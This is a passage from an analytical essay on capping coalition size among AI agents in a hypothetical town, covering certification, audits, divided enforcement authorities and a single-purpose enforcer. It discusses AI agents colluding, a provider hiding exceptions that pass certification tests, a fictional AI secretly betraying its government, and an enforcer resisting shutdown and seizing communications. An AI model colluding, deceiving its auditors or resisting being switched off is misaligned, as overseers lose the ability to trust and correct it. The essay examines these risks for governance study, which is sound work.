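Building the refusal into agents would solve the problem of the altruistic boycott, in which a grower gives up $10 a day by refusing to trade with an oversized bloc. Her agent would refuse regardless of the loss. But the grower chooses the agent, and she would earn more with one that had no such rule. The rule is worth having only if it covers nearly everyone's agents.

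Agents could enforce the cap themselves. If 900 of the town's 1,000 agents deal only with agents that carry a certificate, an uncertified agent has just 99 others to trade with. The same refusal achieves little if only 100 agents take part. So somebody has to get enough agents to join that leaving would mean losing most trading partners, but might not have to force anyone after that.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes that regulators presume a reasoning agent colludes unless the business that wants to use it can show from the agent's behaviour that it doesn't. This would hold machines to a stricter standard than human managers, who may lawfully watch their rivals' prices and match them. The paper argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people find it hard to sustain and courts find it hard to prevent, and that the first reason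 doesn't apply to AI agents. It also argues that competition between AI companies is unlikely to help, because sellers want agents that raise their profits. Voters might well have a similar preference, for an agent that gets them twice as much water.

Some evidence suggests that certified behaviour is achievable. In preliminary experiments, researchers altered the internals of DeepSeek agents to steer them towards competitive prices, and the change carried over to situations that had not been used to produce it. But a cap on alliances requires more of an agent than competitive pricing does, because the agent has to work out how large a coalition is, including any hidden or nested parts, before it signs. An honest agent that receives false membership figures would break the cap without knowing it.

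The companies that build the agents are also hard to check. A few providers supply most of the agents, so a single hidden exception could affect hundreds of residents. If the provider behind 464 of the town's agents made them ignore the cap whenever a proposal would benefit the provider, it would have a bloc almost large enough to win any vote, and every agent in it would hold a valid certificate. The provider could also pass the tests honestly and change the model the next night. Idowu and colleagues ask how much a model can change before it counts as a new one, and there is no agreed answer.

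They recommend that the people who train agents should not also set the thresholds for detecting collusion, and that outsiders should audit the results. The town could require a new test after every update and let competing providers' agents look for hidden exceptions. But an auditor who can withdraw a certificate can put 464 agents out of action at once, and so holds considerable central power even without guards. Several competing auditors would each have less power, but they might lower their standards to win business, as credit-rating agencies did when banks paid them to rate mortgage bonds before 2008.

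### Several authorities

Two federal agencies, the states and private victims can all bring cases to enforce American competition law. In *California v. American Stores* (1990), the Federal Trade Commission had accepted the merger of two supermarket chains after the companies agreed to sell some stores. California sued anyway, and the US Supreme Court held that a court could order a break-up at the state's request. States also sued to block Nexstar's purchase of Tegna, which a federal regulator had approved.

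This makes it harder for a coalition to escape by winning over one authority. Whether it also makes enforcement safer depends on how many authorities have to agree. Suppose the town has three, and a bloc has a 20% chance of capturing each, independently of the others. The bloc escapes punishment if it captures enough authorities to block a decision, and it can use the cap against its opponents if it captures enough to make one.

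| Who can order a break-up | Chance that the bloc can escape | Chance that it can attack opponents |
|---|---|---|
| A single authority | 20% | 20% |
| Any one of three | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Any two of three | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| All three together | 48.8% | 0.8% |

Requiring two of the three authorities to agree roughly halves both risks compared with a single authority. If any one of them can act alone, a guilty bloc is almost certain to be punished, but there is a nearly even chance that the bloc can turn at least one authority on innocent people. The US reduces this danger by letting many parties bring a case but leaving the decision to a court. The town could likewise let anyone accuse a bloc but require two authorities to approve a break-up.

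The improvement depends on the authorities being independent. If all three use the same provider's AI system to read agents' messages, one hidden flaw could corrupt them all, and the chance of failure would go back to 20%. The authorities might also collude, as Cowen expected of private protection agencies. An offender can also exploit disagreements between the authorities. Standard Oil could get around Ohio's order to leave its trust because New Jersey had changed its law to let one company own shares in others.

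The separate authorities also share one police force, so dividing authority spreads the power to decide more than the power to enforce. The town could instead give each of the three authorities a third of the police. No authority could then break up a large bloc alone, and two could overpower the third. But any two that stayed together would form the kind of alliance that the cap forbids.

### A machine with one task

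People might accept a powerful enforcer if it could never do anything except enforce the cap. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, American and Chinese AI systems jointly design an enforcer of this kind. This successor, Consensus-1, has the overriding purpose of enforcing a treaty between the two countries, and no later order or retraining can change that purpose. Both countries gradually replace their chips with ones that can run only Consensus-1 and reveal any tampering, so neither can back out alone.

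Such an enforcer would have advantages over a committee of five. It would gain nothing from money or a second term, and it would have no family to threaten. Eucken worried that a state that owned a monopoly would come to enjoy the profits, but a machine whose only goal was to enforce the cap would have no use for them.

However, a narrow purpose doesn't by itself limit a machine's power. If the town tells a capable machine to make sure that no coalition ever exceeds 50 members, the machine has a reason to read every message, because any of them might be an invitation to join. It also has a reason to stop residents from switching it off, since a coalition might form while it is off. It could even serve its purpose by cutting the town's communications so that no coalition can form at all. Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that almost any final goal gives a sufficiently capable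 AI reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, and the goal of policing everyone else seems to give it more such reasons than most goals do.

Limiting what the machine can do is more useful than limiting its goals. A vote-counting program that ignored every ballot after a coalition's fiftieth would enforce part of the cap and could do nothing else. It would have no guards, couldn't read messages, and wouldn't need much intelligence. But it would need a list of coalitions, which takes judgement to compile, and whoever compiled the list would control the count. It also couldn't stop forty landowners from pooling their drones. Enforcing more of the cap would require a machine with more intelligence and force.

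A purpose that nobody can change is also dangerous if it contains a mistake. If the town grew to 2,000 people, a limit of 50 members would be 2.5% of the population, half the share the residents had chosen. They could make the rule amendable by an 80% vote, but the machine that identifies votes from unlawful alliances would then also determine whether an amendment had passed.

The residents would have to trust whoever built the machine. In the *AI 2027* ending with the treaty, the Chinese AI system secretly has its own aims and betrays its government during the negotiations. China's leaders rely on that system for advice, so they can't tell that the treaty isn't the one they think they have signed. In the other ending, the systems on both sides have their own aims, and their joint successor eventually kills almost everyone. Both endings are fictional, but the difficulty is real, because a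 promise that a machine's purpose is narrow doesn't help people who can't check it.

### Competing with towns that have no cap

Even a perfectly enforced cap would apply only within the town. If the agents of a neighbouring town, also of 1,000 people, had all merged into one, the thirty growers would face a single buyer when they sold their tomatoes there, and it could play them off against each other. The neighbouring town might also try to take the reservoir.

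The US faced a milder version of the trading problem and gave up part of its ban on cartels. Congress wanted American exporters to be able to compete with foreign cartels, so the Webb–Pomerene Act of 1918 lets them combine to sell abroad, provided they don't restrain trade at home. The town could give its growers a similar exemption, but if thirty growers meet every morning to set the price for the neighbours, that price may influence what they charge at home.

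Defence needs a larger exemption. If defenders need a third of an attacker's strength, holding off 1,000 people takes 334, or seven lawful blocs acting together. Such an alliance could disband within the hour after dealing with an offender inside the town, but a lasting threat from a neighbour would require it to stay ready, and it would be the strongest body in town. Kaufman and colleagues note that ancient republics were small and vulnerable to empires. Some formed confederations to defend themselves, but members that stayed independent could still leave the fighting to others.

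An uncapped society doesn't always win. Walter Scheidel argued in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe grew rich and powerful partly because no empire reunited it after Rome fell, so its states had to keep competing. A merged town might stagnate, or waste its strength controlling people who never wanted to merge. But the advantages of competition can take centuries to appear, and the capped town would have to survive until then.

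The two towns could both agree to keep a cap, but each would have to worry that the other might merge in secret. By merging in pairs, the agents of a town of 1,000 could become a single agent in less than two minutes. This speed means a town could wait rather than merge first, as long as it would notice its neighbour merging and the neighbour couldn't do decisive harm in the first two minutes. It might keep its cap in ordinary times and merge only in an emergency. Afterwards, its residents would have to persuade the merged agent to let their agents separate again.
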